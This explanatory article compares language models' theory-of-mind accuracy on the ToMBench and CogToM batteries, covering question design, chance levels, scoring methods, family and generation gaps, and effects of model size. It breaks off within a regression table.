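# How theory-of-mind accuracy differs between language models: families, sizes and kinds of mental state

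## What do these test batteries ask, and how is accuracy counted?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions to others and to predict behaviour from them. The psychologist David Premack coined the term in the 1970s, and much of the research since then has studied young children. More recently, researchers have begun to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known early studies used stories about mistaken beliefs. Later ones use batteries, which are sets of tests that cover several kinds of mental state and are given to every model in the same way. Researchers can then check whether a model that does well on questions about emotions also does well on questions about what another person can see.

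The two broadest batteries are *ToMBench* and *CogToM*. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions for *ToMBench*. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,513 for *CogToM*, many of them of kinds that earlier batteries had skipped. Both batteries exist in Chinese and English and sort their questions by the same psychological taxonomy.

### The false-belief story

Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, describe the best-known test in the field. An experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally and Ann. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

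The right answer is the basket. Sally missed the move, so she holds a false belief, one that no longer matches reality. The question is useful because of this mismatch. If Sally had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's real location, without considering Sally. Children typically start to pass between the ages of three and five.

The batteries change the objects in the story and add answer options. In one CogToM story, Xiaogang and Xiaoming find a cabbage in a handbag, Xiaoming leaves the room, and Xiaogang moves the cabbage to a backpack. The model must choose between backpack, briefcase, plastic bag and handbag. It answers four questions about the scene: where each character will look, and where each thinks the other will look. The last two test second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs), which children get better at reasoning about between five and six.

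### Why false belief was not enough

Psychologists had relied on this one paradigm for decades. Of the 830 studies of young children that Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed, 75.5% measured the understanding of beliefs, 23.9% emotions, 19.6% knowledge and only 4.3% intentions. Children develop these abilities at different ages, so a child's result on the Sally story is a poor guide to the others. Some experiments suggest that infants partly understand other people's intentions at 12 to 18 months and their desires at around 18 months, though psychologists dispute how to interpret such experiments. The understanding of sarcasm, white lies and social gaffes continues to develop through adolescence.

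*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over language models that ran through 2023. One study gave models 20 stories of each of two false-belief types and became a standard citation for the view that theory of mind had emerged in them spontaneously. A reply showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. Ma and colleagues use the dispute to point out three problems with testing language models. The existing tests covered few mental states, so success on one encouraged claims about all of them. The stories, or papers describing them, had probably been in the training text. And a model could learn surface patterns, such as the person who left the room always looking in the first container, without any wider skill.

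An example of the second complaint comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, for a Sally-Anne test with its answer. Both produced the story almost exactly as it appears in textbooks. A model that can recite a test has at least been exposed to it before. Testing more categories directly addresses the first complaint but not the second, which requires new stories. It also makes the third less likely to determine the result, because a trick that works for moved objects is of little use for explaining a white lie.

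### The seven categories

Both batteries are based on a taxonomy called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space). To create it, Beaudoin and colleagues collected 220 existing measures for children under six and sorted them by what they measured. This produced seven categories, which they divided into 39 abilities. The table gives a shortened example from the two batteries for each category, and the number of abilities each scheme distinguishes.

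| Category | Example | ATOMS | ToMBench | CogToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | A lover of extreme sports takes a friend on a roller coaster, and she shuts her eyes tight. How does each of them feel? | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Desires | Ayaka grimaces at carrots and cookies but enjoys broccoli. You like cookies. Which food do you hand her when she asks for more? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intentions | A man tastes his partner's cooking and asks whether they have stopped buying salt. What does he mean? | 5 | 4 | 4 |
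| Percepts | A die with a picture on each face lies on a table, and you see the sun. What does the person opposite see? | 4 | none | 3 |
| Knowledge | You write to a pen pal on the equator about building a snowman. How do you bring up snow? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Beliefs | A bag with a cabbage label holds a hat. What does someone who has never opened it expect to find? | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-literal communication | A girl ignores the meal her mother has cooked, and the mother angrily calls her polite. Why? | 7 | 6 | 6 |
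| Total | | 39 | 31 | 36 |

From here on, "category" means one of these seven groups. An ability is a specific skill within a category, such as understanding that people may hide an emotion. A task is a test format, and one task may draw on several abilities. For instance, the Strange Stories task includes stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and mixed feelings.

Beaudoin and colleagues built ATOMS mainly to organise a large literature of tests, and its seven categories may not match separate faculties in the human mind, let alone in a language model. Many tests could fit more than one category, and they put each where they thought it fitted best. ToMBench and CogToM sometimes classify similar questions differently. Both contain a nearly identical story about a six-year-old who wants to persuade her father to visit a noisy amusement park. ToMBench files it under the influence of desires on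 actions and emotions, while CogToM files it under the understanding that different people want different things. Both labels fall within the Desires category, but other disagreements cross category boundaries, so a category name only roughly describes what its questions have in common.

### How the questions came about

Chen and colleagues, who presented ToMBench at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in August 2024, wrote every story themselves in order to avoid material that models might have memorised. They began with eight tasks from the psychological literature:

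- Unexpected Outcome Test: why does someone feel the opposite of what the situation would suggest?
- Scalar Implicature Task: how many items does a partial report such as "almost a third" imply?
- Persuasion Story Task: which argument would change this person's mind?
- False Belief Task: where will someone look, or what will they expect to find?
- Ambiguous Story Task: what do glances and gestures between other people mean to an onlooker?
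- Hinting Test: what does an indirect remark ask for?
- Strange Story Task: is what the character says true, and why say it?
- Faux-pas Recognition Test: did anyone say something inappropriate, and did they know enough to avoid it?

These eight provided 2,470 questions but covered only 19 of the abilities in ATOMS. The team wrote another 390 questions to cover 12 more, with at least 20 for each. Posts on Reddit, Twitter, Zhihu and Weibo inspired these questions, so most are set in schools, offices and families. The team wrote in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate the text into simple present-tense English without showing it the answers, and checked the translation by hand.

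ToMBench uses 31 of the 39 entries on the ATOMS list. It leaves out all the entries on percepts, on the ground that such tests need visual cues. It also drops three entries that mix several abilities and one that involves reading intentions into ambiguous visual figures.

CogToM first appeared in January 2026, and Tong and colleagues published it at ACL that July. It has 46 tasks, 18 of which they count as new to language-model testing. They put two separate abilities in place of the ATOMS entry that combines several aspects of emotion. They also dropped the combined entries for beliefs and for non-literal communication, along with the entry on ambiguous visual figures. They kept three of the four percept abilities by describing in words what a child would normally see. In the die example in the table, the story states that opposite faces add up to seven and that the pictures from one to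 six are sun, moon, stars, clouds, umbrella and snowflake. If you see the sun (one), the person across the table sees the snowflake (six). Another percept task describes four objects on a table and asks how they would line up for someone standing to the left, to the right or opposite. A written description may not test the same thing as the scene itself, and Tong and colleagues concede that some of the original tests' realism is lost.

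The construction also differs from ToMBench's. Tong and colleagues had experts write five to ten sets of questions per task, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate more on the same pattern. Pairs of trained graduate students independently answered the resulting questions, and another expert settled disagreements and removed bad items. Machine generation failed for two tasks. For the scalar implicature questions, a person had to redo the numbers. For the four-object table, the team used a script to swap new nouns into five handwritten examples, so its 300 questions are far less varied than a reader might expect from their number.

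Test batteries sometimes use the same task name for different tests. ToMBench's Unexpected Outcome Test has a boy receive a bicycle for his birthday and asks why he is disappointed (he was hoping for a computer). CogToM's Unexpected Outcome Task is the Sally story with an extra step. Two people find a cabbage in a handbag and leave, and a third person moves it to a briefcase. One of the two returns, finds it there and moves it to a backpack. Then the other comes back, and the model must say where each will look. Both batteries count these questions towards the same ATOMS ability, the false belief that arises when an expected sequence breaks. Tong and colleagues note that their reading of the task differs from ToMBench's, and it would be a mistake to compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing.

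### Options, guessing and order

Accuracy in both batteries is the share of questions on which the model picks the option in the answer key. The model reads a story, a question and the options, and returns a letter. It cannot abstain, and ToMBench instructs it to pick a letter at random if the story gives too little information to answer.

Any such score should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random choice. CogToM always offers four options, so chance is 25%. ToMBench offers four options for most questions but only two for yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Some of the abilities it tests include both kinds of question. Its questions about self-serving lies come in pairs. The first asks whether the character's statement is true (two options), and the second asks why the character made it (four options). If every pair follows the printed example, chance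 for that ability is halfway between 50% and 25%, or 37.5%. The faux-pas stories have two questions of each kind, so chance is also 37.5%. A score of 40% would therefore be close to chance on self-serving lies but well above it on a set of only four-option questions.

Chance here means the accuracy of blind guessing. A model can score higher just by choosing among the options that appear in the story. In the CogToM story about the bag with the cabbage label, the options are a ruler, a cabbage, a compass and a hat. The ruler and compass aren't in the story, and choosing at random between the cabbage and the hat gives 50%.

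The order of the options matters too, because some models tend to pick a particular letter regardless of the option beside it. Both teams therefore asked each question five times with the options rearranged. Chen and colleagues shuffled the options and used the model's most frequent answer. They scored the two GPT-4 versions on a single round, because those models' answers had barely changed with the order in a pilot. Tong and colleagues moved the options through all four positions, added one further random order, and averaged the accuracy over the five attempts.

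If a model picks the right option in three of the five orders, ToMBench's vote counts the question as fully right, while CogToM's average gives it 60%. The difference can add up. A model that chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time would score 40% by averaging, but about 51% by a vote over five independent attempts with ties broken at random. Voting lowers the score instead when a model leans weakly towards one particular wrong option. For this reason alone, a difference of a few points between a model's ToMBench and CogToM scores would mean little.

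CogToM's headline figures are averages of the Chinese and English results, while ToMBench reports the two languages separately. ToMBench also asks every question twice, once requesting only the answer and once telling the model to reason step by step first. CogToM requests only the answer.

### What an average can hide

To score a category in ToMBench, Chen and colleagues calculate the accuracy for each ability and then average these accuracies, giving each ability equal weight however many questions it has. The overall score is the mean of the six category scores.

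The English Knowledge score of GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, shows the effect of this. The model scored 48.1% when asked for only the answers. All four abilities in the category use four-option questions, so chance is 25% and 48.1% looks middling. These are the four scores behind it, with the number of right answers calculated from the percentages.

| Knowledge ability | Example | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
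|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and pretend play | A robot in an undersea city has never known of birds. It moves its arms like wings. What is it imitating? | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Percepts and knowledge | Lilei is out of the hall when Xiaoli moves a vest. Does he know where it is now? | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Information and knowledge | Almost every letter to a company holds a cheque. Laura opens three of today's five and finds two. How many of the five do you now think hold one? | 200 | 88 | 44.0% |
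| Knowledge and attention | A friend was away when the others played with the third of three new toys. Which toy excites her when she returns? | 20 | 9 | 45.0% |

The category average is (3.3 + 100 + 44.0 + 45.0) ÷ 4 = 48.1. Two of the four scores are near that average, and the other two are far from it. The model correctly answered all 40 questions about what a person had failed to see, but only one of the 30 pretend-play questions. A model that scored about 48% on each ability would have about the same category average, even though its scores on these two abilities would be very different.

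The pretend-play score is also well below chance. Blind guessing would get seven or eight of the 30 questions right on average, and one or none only about twice in a thousand attempts. Something in these questions drew the model towards the wrong options, most likely the resemblance between a wing-like movement and an option that names a bird. The 45% on attention could more easily be luck, because it represents nine right answers out of 20, and blind guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25.

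Averaging over abilities makes little difference here. Counting all 290 Knowledge questions equally gives 138 right answers, or 47.6%. The averaging matters a good deal for Non-literal communication, where 560 of the 748 questions concern faux pas. If every question counted equally, faux pas would have three-quarters of the weight in that category's score, but averaging over abilities gives it one-sixth, the same as sarcasm, which has 26 questions.

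This makes sense if the aim is to cover the abilities evenly, but it gives each question in a small set much more weight. One more right answer on the 20 attention questions raises the score for that ability by 5 points, the Knowledge category score by 1.25 and the overall ToMBench score by about 0.2. One more right answer on the faux pas questions raises the overall score by 0.005, about 42 times less.

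## How do proprietary and open-weight families compare, and how much has each generation gained?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every open-weight model on ToMBench. By late 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on CogToM. It is less clear whether open-weight models have caught up in general, because the CogToM comparison left out models from Anthropic and Google, and every model had to answer without written reasoning. Very few scores exist on either benchmark for models released in 2026.

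### The 2023 models

Chen and colleagues tested ten models on ToMBench, four from OpenAI and six with open weights. They also split the Chinese version among 20 graduate students. The students averaged 85.4% accuracy across the eight tasks, while the best model, GPT-4-1106 (the November 2023 version of GPT-4), averaged 75.3%.

The table gives the other overall score, the mean of the six category scores, for models that answered without step-by-step prompting. The students scored 86.1% on this measure.

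| Model | Developer | Access | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | OpenAI | proprietary | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | proprietary | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | OpenAI | proprietary | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | OpenAI | proprietary | 57.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | open-weight | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | open-weight | 51.3 | 45.8 |
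| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral AI | open-weight | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | Meta | open-weight | 45.7 | 40.4 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | Baichuan | open-weight | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | open-weight | 37.3 | 46.8 |

In 2023, the best proprietary model, GPT-4, beat the best open-weight model by 20 points in English and 17 in Chinese. Other proprietary models had little of that lead. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous generation, scored 10 to 16 points below the GPT-4 version of the same month, depending on the month and language. Qwen-14B scored three or four points below GPT-3.5 in English and about the same in Chinese.

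The open-weight models in this test were also small. All but Mixtral had between 6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Chen and colleagues did not include the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had already released, so their results are weak evidence of how the best open-weight models of 2023 would have done.

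The table also shows that updates within a generation don't reliably improve accuracy. Between June and November 2023, GPT-4 gained 7.5 points in English and lost 2.1 in Chinese, while GPT-3.5 gained 1.3 in English and lost 1.3 in Chinese. ChatGLM3-6B scored 9.5 points higher in Chinese than in English, although the questions differ only in translation. Chen and colleagues found that the differences between the two languages were statistically significant (p = 0.016). A ranking based on a difference of a few points in one language may well reverse in the other, as it did for the two GPT-4 versions.

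Two other studies from the same period compared models with people more directly. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2023) gave 11 models the same tests as 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. Children aged 7 and 8 took Sally-Anne tests and Strange Stories, while those aged 9 and 10 answered true-or-false questions about what one character thinks another believes or intends. On the Sally-Anne tests and Strange Stories, children and models also had to explain their answers, and the explanation was worth twice as many points as the answer.

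Most of the models did better than the children on the ordinary Sally-Anne test, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so on the second-order version. Across all the tests, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT models did better than the other models, and often better than the children.

One company's apparent win is hard to interpret because the models also differed in size and training. Four of the 11 models were base models, which had only learned to continue text, and three of those four had open weights. The only open-weight models with instruction training had 7 and 11 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 175 billion or more for their proprietary counterparts. OpenAI's GPT-3 was large and had instruction training but still scored low throughout, so those two factors were not sufficient for high scores.

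The other study, *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT and Llama 2 models with adults on five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat the adults on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognise faux pas, the only test on which Llama 2 did better than people. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew about the sensitive fact, they found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory. It seemed to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said. GPT-4 scored low mostly because it avoided committing to a conclusion.

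### From Llama 2 to GPT-5.1

CogToM covers a longer period. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models on it, dating from July 2023 to late 2025. Six are proprietary: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4-Fast from xAI, and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba. The other 16 are open-weight models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The Llama 2 models at the start of this period scored between 45% and 55%, where random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 scored above 80%, so the share of wrong answers fell from about half to less than a fifth in a little over two years.

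Some of that improvement is due to size. The two Llama 2 models in the test have 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the models at the top are far larger. Qwen2.5-7B better shows the effect of newer training alone. Alibaba released it in September 2024, and it outscored Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, which are older and considerably bigger, so size can't explain its lead. Its training text or instruction training may have been better, but the newer text may also have contained more stories of this type. Although Tong and colleagues wrote new questions, most of the test formats are decades old.

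The newest Llama model in CogToM is Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. CogToM therefore shows that the small Llama models score below the large Qwen ones, but not whether Meta fell behind Alibaba as a developer. The same caution applies to Mistral AI, whose two tested models both date from 2023.

Progress within OpenAI's line is easier to see on a single task. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a version of the moved-object story. The model had to say how likely the character was to look in each of several containers, rather than choose one. She had left the object in the blue container, so the right response puts nearly all the probability there. Across 810 trials, GPT-5 did this almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the others, as if the question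 were where the object could be. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in another.

That is a big improvement for one generation, but unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5 reasons before it answers. The study tested GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort but not without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning.

As in CogToM, newer models tend to do better on *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 models on 15 cognitive functions, one of which is theory of mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall, and Claude-3-Haiku, GPT-4 and Qwen3-8B were among the weaker ones. However, the overall score mostly reflects other abilities, such as recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge.

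### The ceiling on older tasks

Recent models score so similarly partly because many of the questions have become too easy to separate them. Tong and colleagues calculated the average accuracy of all 22 models on each question. These averages cluster between 90% and 100% for the 28 tasks used in earlier language-model tests. They vary much more for the 18 new tasks, where a substantial share of questions fall below 60%.

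This is a ceiling effect. A question that nearly every model gets right can't be used to tell which models are better. The average includes the weakest models, so if just three of the 22 always missed a question, its average would be at most 86%. A question that averages above 90% is therefore one that almost every model gets right, including most of those from 2023.

About half of CogToM's 8,513 questions belong to the older tasks, so the overall score can understate how much models differ on the newer, harder ones. If two models both get 95% of the older half right, but one gets 65% of the newer half and the other 75%, their overall scores would be 80% and 85%, a difference of five points instead of ten.

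If two models differ by two points overall and are equally good on the older half, they differ by about four on the newer half. The ceiling makes Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 look more alike than they are, but a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and Qwen-14B in 2023 would still show in the overall score.

A score above 80% on CogToM also doesn't mean a model has nearly reached the students' 85.4% on ToMBench, because the questions are different. Tong and colleagues did not have a separate group of people take the finished test. Accuracy on CogToM measures agreement with the experts who settled the answer key.

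### Has the gap closed?

Tong and colleagues conclude that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is narrowing, and that Qwen3-235B is comparable to GPT-5.1 or better. The conclusion seems sound for those two models on that battery, because the way the questions were written should, if anything, have favoured GPT-5.1. It wrote most of them and proposed the answers, and an expert revised or discarded questions where the annotators disagreed with its answer. This probably removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong, but Qwen3-235B still did at least as well.

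The wider claim that open-weight models have caught up with proprietary ones has much weaker support. Only three of the proprietary models date from the second half of 2025. One is Grok-4-Fast, which xAI built for speed and low cost. Another is Qwen3-Max, which comes from Alibaba, the same company that makes Qwen3-235B. In practice, GPT-5.1 is the only model representing the proprietary frontier outside Alibaba.

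GPT-5.1 may not be the best representative of proprietary models. *OmniToM* (2026) uses stories from seven of ToMBench's eight tasks, but asks the model to label the beliefs in them, for example by content and source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher average than GPT-5 on each of four kinds of label, by 0.7 to 5.5 points. These figures can't be applied directly to CogToM, because GPT-5.1 is a later model than GPT-5 and the task is different. They still suggest that a model as accurate as OpenAI's may be less accurate than Google's.

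*OmniToM* also includes open-weight models, and they score well below the proprietary ones. On one kind of label, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 88 across the seven tasks and GPT-5 averaged 84, while seven open-weight models from Google, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Meta averaged between 54 and 73. The largest of the seven has 123 billion parameters, and they do not include Qwen3-235B or anything from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so the contrast with CogToM may come from the choice of models. Alternatively, labelling every belief in a story may be harder than picking one of four options, and may reveal differences that multiple choice hides. Running Qwen3-235B on *OmniToM* would help to decide between these explanations.

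Even less evidence is available for Anthropic's models. In *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか* (roughly, "Are theory-of-mind benchmark scores related to dialogue ability?"), Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran ToMBench on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok-4. They published only the correlations between ToMBench accuracy and scores on six dialogue games, not the accuracies themselves, so the models' accuracies can't be compared. The correlation with the average game score was 0.66, below the threshold of about 0.75 for statistical significance with seven models.

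Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 along with several open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1, followed by the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 at 64.2 and GPT-5 with reasoning at 63.6. Theory of mind accounts for only a sixteenth of the overall score, because it is one of four functions in one of four equally weighted parts. A model could score ten points lower on theory of mind and lose only about 0.6 points overall, so the close overall scores don't show that open-weight models have caught up in theory of mind.

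A separate problem is that the test bans written reasoning for every model. This suits the version of Qwen3-235B in the test, which Alibaba built to answer directly. But OpenAI sells GPT-5.1 as a model that can also reason at length before answering, and many people use it that way. If reasoning helps with these questions, the test underestimates how well GPT-5.1 does for those people. *DialToM* (2026), which tests whether models can forecast how a conversation will go, asks ordinary models to answer directly but lets reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro reason internally, as their developers intend.

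The CogToM rule compares what models can do in a single step, while the *DialToM* rule compares what a user would get, so neither is fairer for every purpose. Qwen3-235B's result supports the claim that open-weight models now match proprietary ones in a single step, though it was compared with only one proprietary model. The result doesn't show whether users would get equal accuracy from both.

### Models released in 2026

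Only two 2026 language models seem to have scores on either battery, and both are among the cheaper ones. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Jev-ToM*, together with some older models, on parts of nine theory-of-mind tests, including 730 English questions from ToMBench and 2,154 from CogToM. They set GPT-5.6 Luna to low reasoning effort and switched off DeepSeek's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

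| Model | Access | ToMBench subset | CogToM subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | proprietary | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | proprietary | 73.8 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open-weight | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 59.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | proprietary | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | open-weight | 48.1 | 49.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 3.8 points on both subsets. The difference could be due to chance on the subset of 730 questions, but that is less likely on the subset of 2,154. The lead is much smaller than GPT-4's lead over the open-weight models of 2023, and Luna had the advantage of some reasoning. The comparison covers cheaper models, not the strongest in either family.

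The table also gives a rough measure of progress at that end. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 7 points higher on ToMBench and 9 points higher on CogToM than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024. But GPT-4.1-nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as its smallest and cheapest model, does worse than GPT-4o-mini on both benchmarks.

The top row is very odd. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 gets 75.1%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and even GPT-5.6 Luna. The same 2023 model scored 58.7% in English when Chen and colleagues tested it. The subset has a different mix of categories from the full battery, but that explains very little of the gap. With its original score in each category, the model would get about 61% on the subset.

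That leaves about 14 points unexplained. The 730 questions may be easier than the rest of ToMBench. If so, the other scores in the column are also too high, and GPT-5.6 Luna might do worse on the full battery than GPT-4 did in 2023. Or the service Chung and colleagues used, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, may have supplied a different model under the old name. Their results do not show which explanation is right. Until someone repeats the run, the scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 74.8% for GPT-4-1106 are not good evidence that OpenAI has made no progress in three years. The methods also differ, since Chung and colleagues showed each question with its options in a single order and weighted all the questions equally.

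All seven models do worse on the ToMBench questions than on the CogToM ones, even though some ToMBench questions are easier to guess because they have only two options. None of the ToMBench scores is close to 100%, so the ceiling that Tong and colleagues found on their older tasks evidently does not extend to the whole of ToMBench.

Jev, a proprietary system from TypeSafe AI, had the highest score on the ToMBench subset, 76.7%. It does not generate text, but takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a choice with a probability for each option. It also scored 81.3% on the CogToM subset, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. Four small open-weight models with the same kind of output scored between 41% and 51% on ToMBench. This is another wide gap between proprietary and open-weight models, though the open-weight models whose sizes are stated have only 0.6 and 2 billion parameters.

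A limited search of preprints found no ToMBench or CogToM scores for the best-known recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Alibaba's 2026 Qwen models. Scores may exist elsewhere, such as in the companies' own documents.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four of these models a narrower test, on nested beliefs such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, with up to five layers. Its 1,000 questions are open-ended, and each layer depends on a different event in the story. GPT-6 Sol got 56.2% right, Claude Opus 5.5 36.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 36.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 34.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was therefore within three points of two proprietary models and 22 points behind the third. Even with a single layer, which is close to the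 ordinary Sally-Anne question, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.0%.

People also found these questions hard, answering 33.3% correctly in a small pilot, although they could not reread the stories while answering and the models had access to the full text. The models' low scores therefore do not show that the newest ones are worse than people at tracking beliefs. Scores still differed widely between families that perform similarly on easier tests.

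The order of the families can also change when a model has to act. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents on carrying out tasks in a simulated environment. On its standard cooperative tasks, the average success rate was 53.0% for Google's Gemini Pro, 21.2% for GPT-5.4 and 3.0% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. On the hard version, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 both got 7.6% and GPT-5.4 got 3.0%. The standard tasks are more informative, because every model fails nearly all the hard ones and the ranking there means very little. Tong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on CogToM, so its difficulty here may have more to do with acting over many steps than with working out what others know.

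## Does a larger model of the same family score higher?

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family, but how much better depends heavily on the questions. When a character in a story holds a false belief, accuracy rises steeply with model size. When the character saw everything and holds a true belief, accuracy tends to fall as models get larger, so a test that mixes the two kinds of story shows a much smaller gain. Nearly all of this evidence concerns beliefs rather than emotions, desires or other mental states.

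### Isolating size

A model's accuracy depends on its size, but also on how recent it is, its training data and how its developer tuned it afterwards. These factors tend to change together. Newer training can outweigh size, as when Qwen2.5-7B beat the older and larger Llama-2-13B on CogToM.

Comparing two sizes from the same release removes most of these differences, because developers usually train and tune them in much the same way. Models from different releases in the same family can be trained very differently. Llama 3.1 70B is ten times the size of Llama 2 7B, but Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 2 trillion. If the newer model scores higher, its size may explain little of the difference.

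Even comparing models from a single release may not isolate the effect of size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens but the 2-billion version on only 2 trillion. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, avoided this problem with its Pythia models by training every size on the same text in the same order. But Pythia dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards.

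A comparison of model sizes also needs models with the same kind of tuning. Developers usually train a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. If a large tuned model scores higher than a small base model, the reason could be its size or its tuning.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, while an ordinary "dense" model uses essentially all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, in its layers, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token.

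Some developers put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the Qwen3 model that matched GPT-5.1 on CogToM, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. It has about three times as many parameters as the dense Qwen2.5-72B but uses less than a third as many per token. Whether it is the larger model depends on which count matters for the task, and nobody has established that for theory of mind.

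Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. The experts share the rest of the network, so the model has about 47 billion parameters in total, not 8 × 7 = 56 billion, and about 13 billion are active at a time. It has more than six times as many total parameters as Mistral-7B, a dense model from the same company, but fewer than twice as many active ones.

### Pairs within the two batteries

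Tong and colleagues found that on CogToM, Llama-2-13B scored higher than Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B. Both models in each pair are tuned and come from the same release, so size is the most likely reason for the difference. Tong and colleagues plotted the overall scores without printing them, but the range they give for the Llama 2 models is ten points wide, so nearly doubling the parameters raised the score by at most ten points.

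The exception is Mixtral, which scored about the same as Mistral-7B on ToMBench in English, though it led by almost seven points in Chinese. Chen and colleagues remark that Mixtral does not outperform Mistral-7B on the benchmark, although it is better at other kinds of task, but this is true only of the English results.

The English tie also averages out large differences in two categories. Mixtral scored 12 points higher than Mistral-7B on Intentions and 15 points lower on Knowledge, while the other four categories differed by 1.5 points or less. Without Knowledge, Mixtral would have led by 2.4 points, and a few answers in the smallest question sets can change the Knowledge score a lot. The tie is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't help, especially as Mixtral's advantage in active parameters is fairly small.

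### Forty-eight models on 22 datasets

A few pairs of models can't show whether the pattern is general. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models from seven families (Llama, Qwen, Falcon, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia and Gemma), ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets on pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means.

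The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer option, averaged over the option's tokens so that long options weren't penalised. They took the most probable option as the model's choice, instead of having the model write an answer. This makes it possible to test base models, which often don't follow an instruction to return a letter.

They then sorted the models into small (up to 8 billion parameters), medium (up to 32 billion) and large (up to 72 billion). They estimated the effect of size with a regression that allowed for differences between families, between base and tuned models, and between datasets. These are the estimates, each with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the regression's assumptions.

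| Comparison | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Medium over small | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Large over medium | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Tuned over base | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

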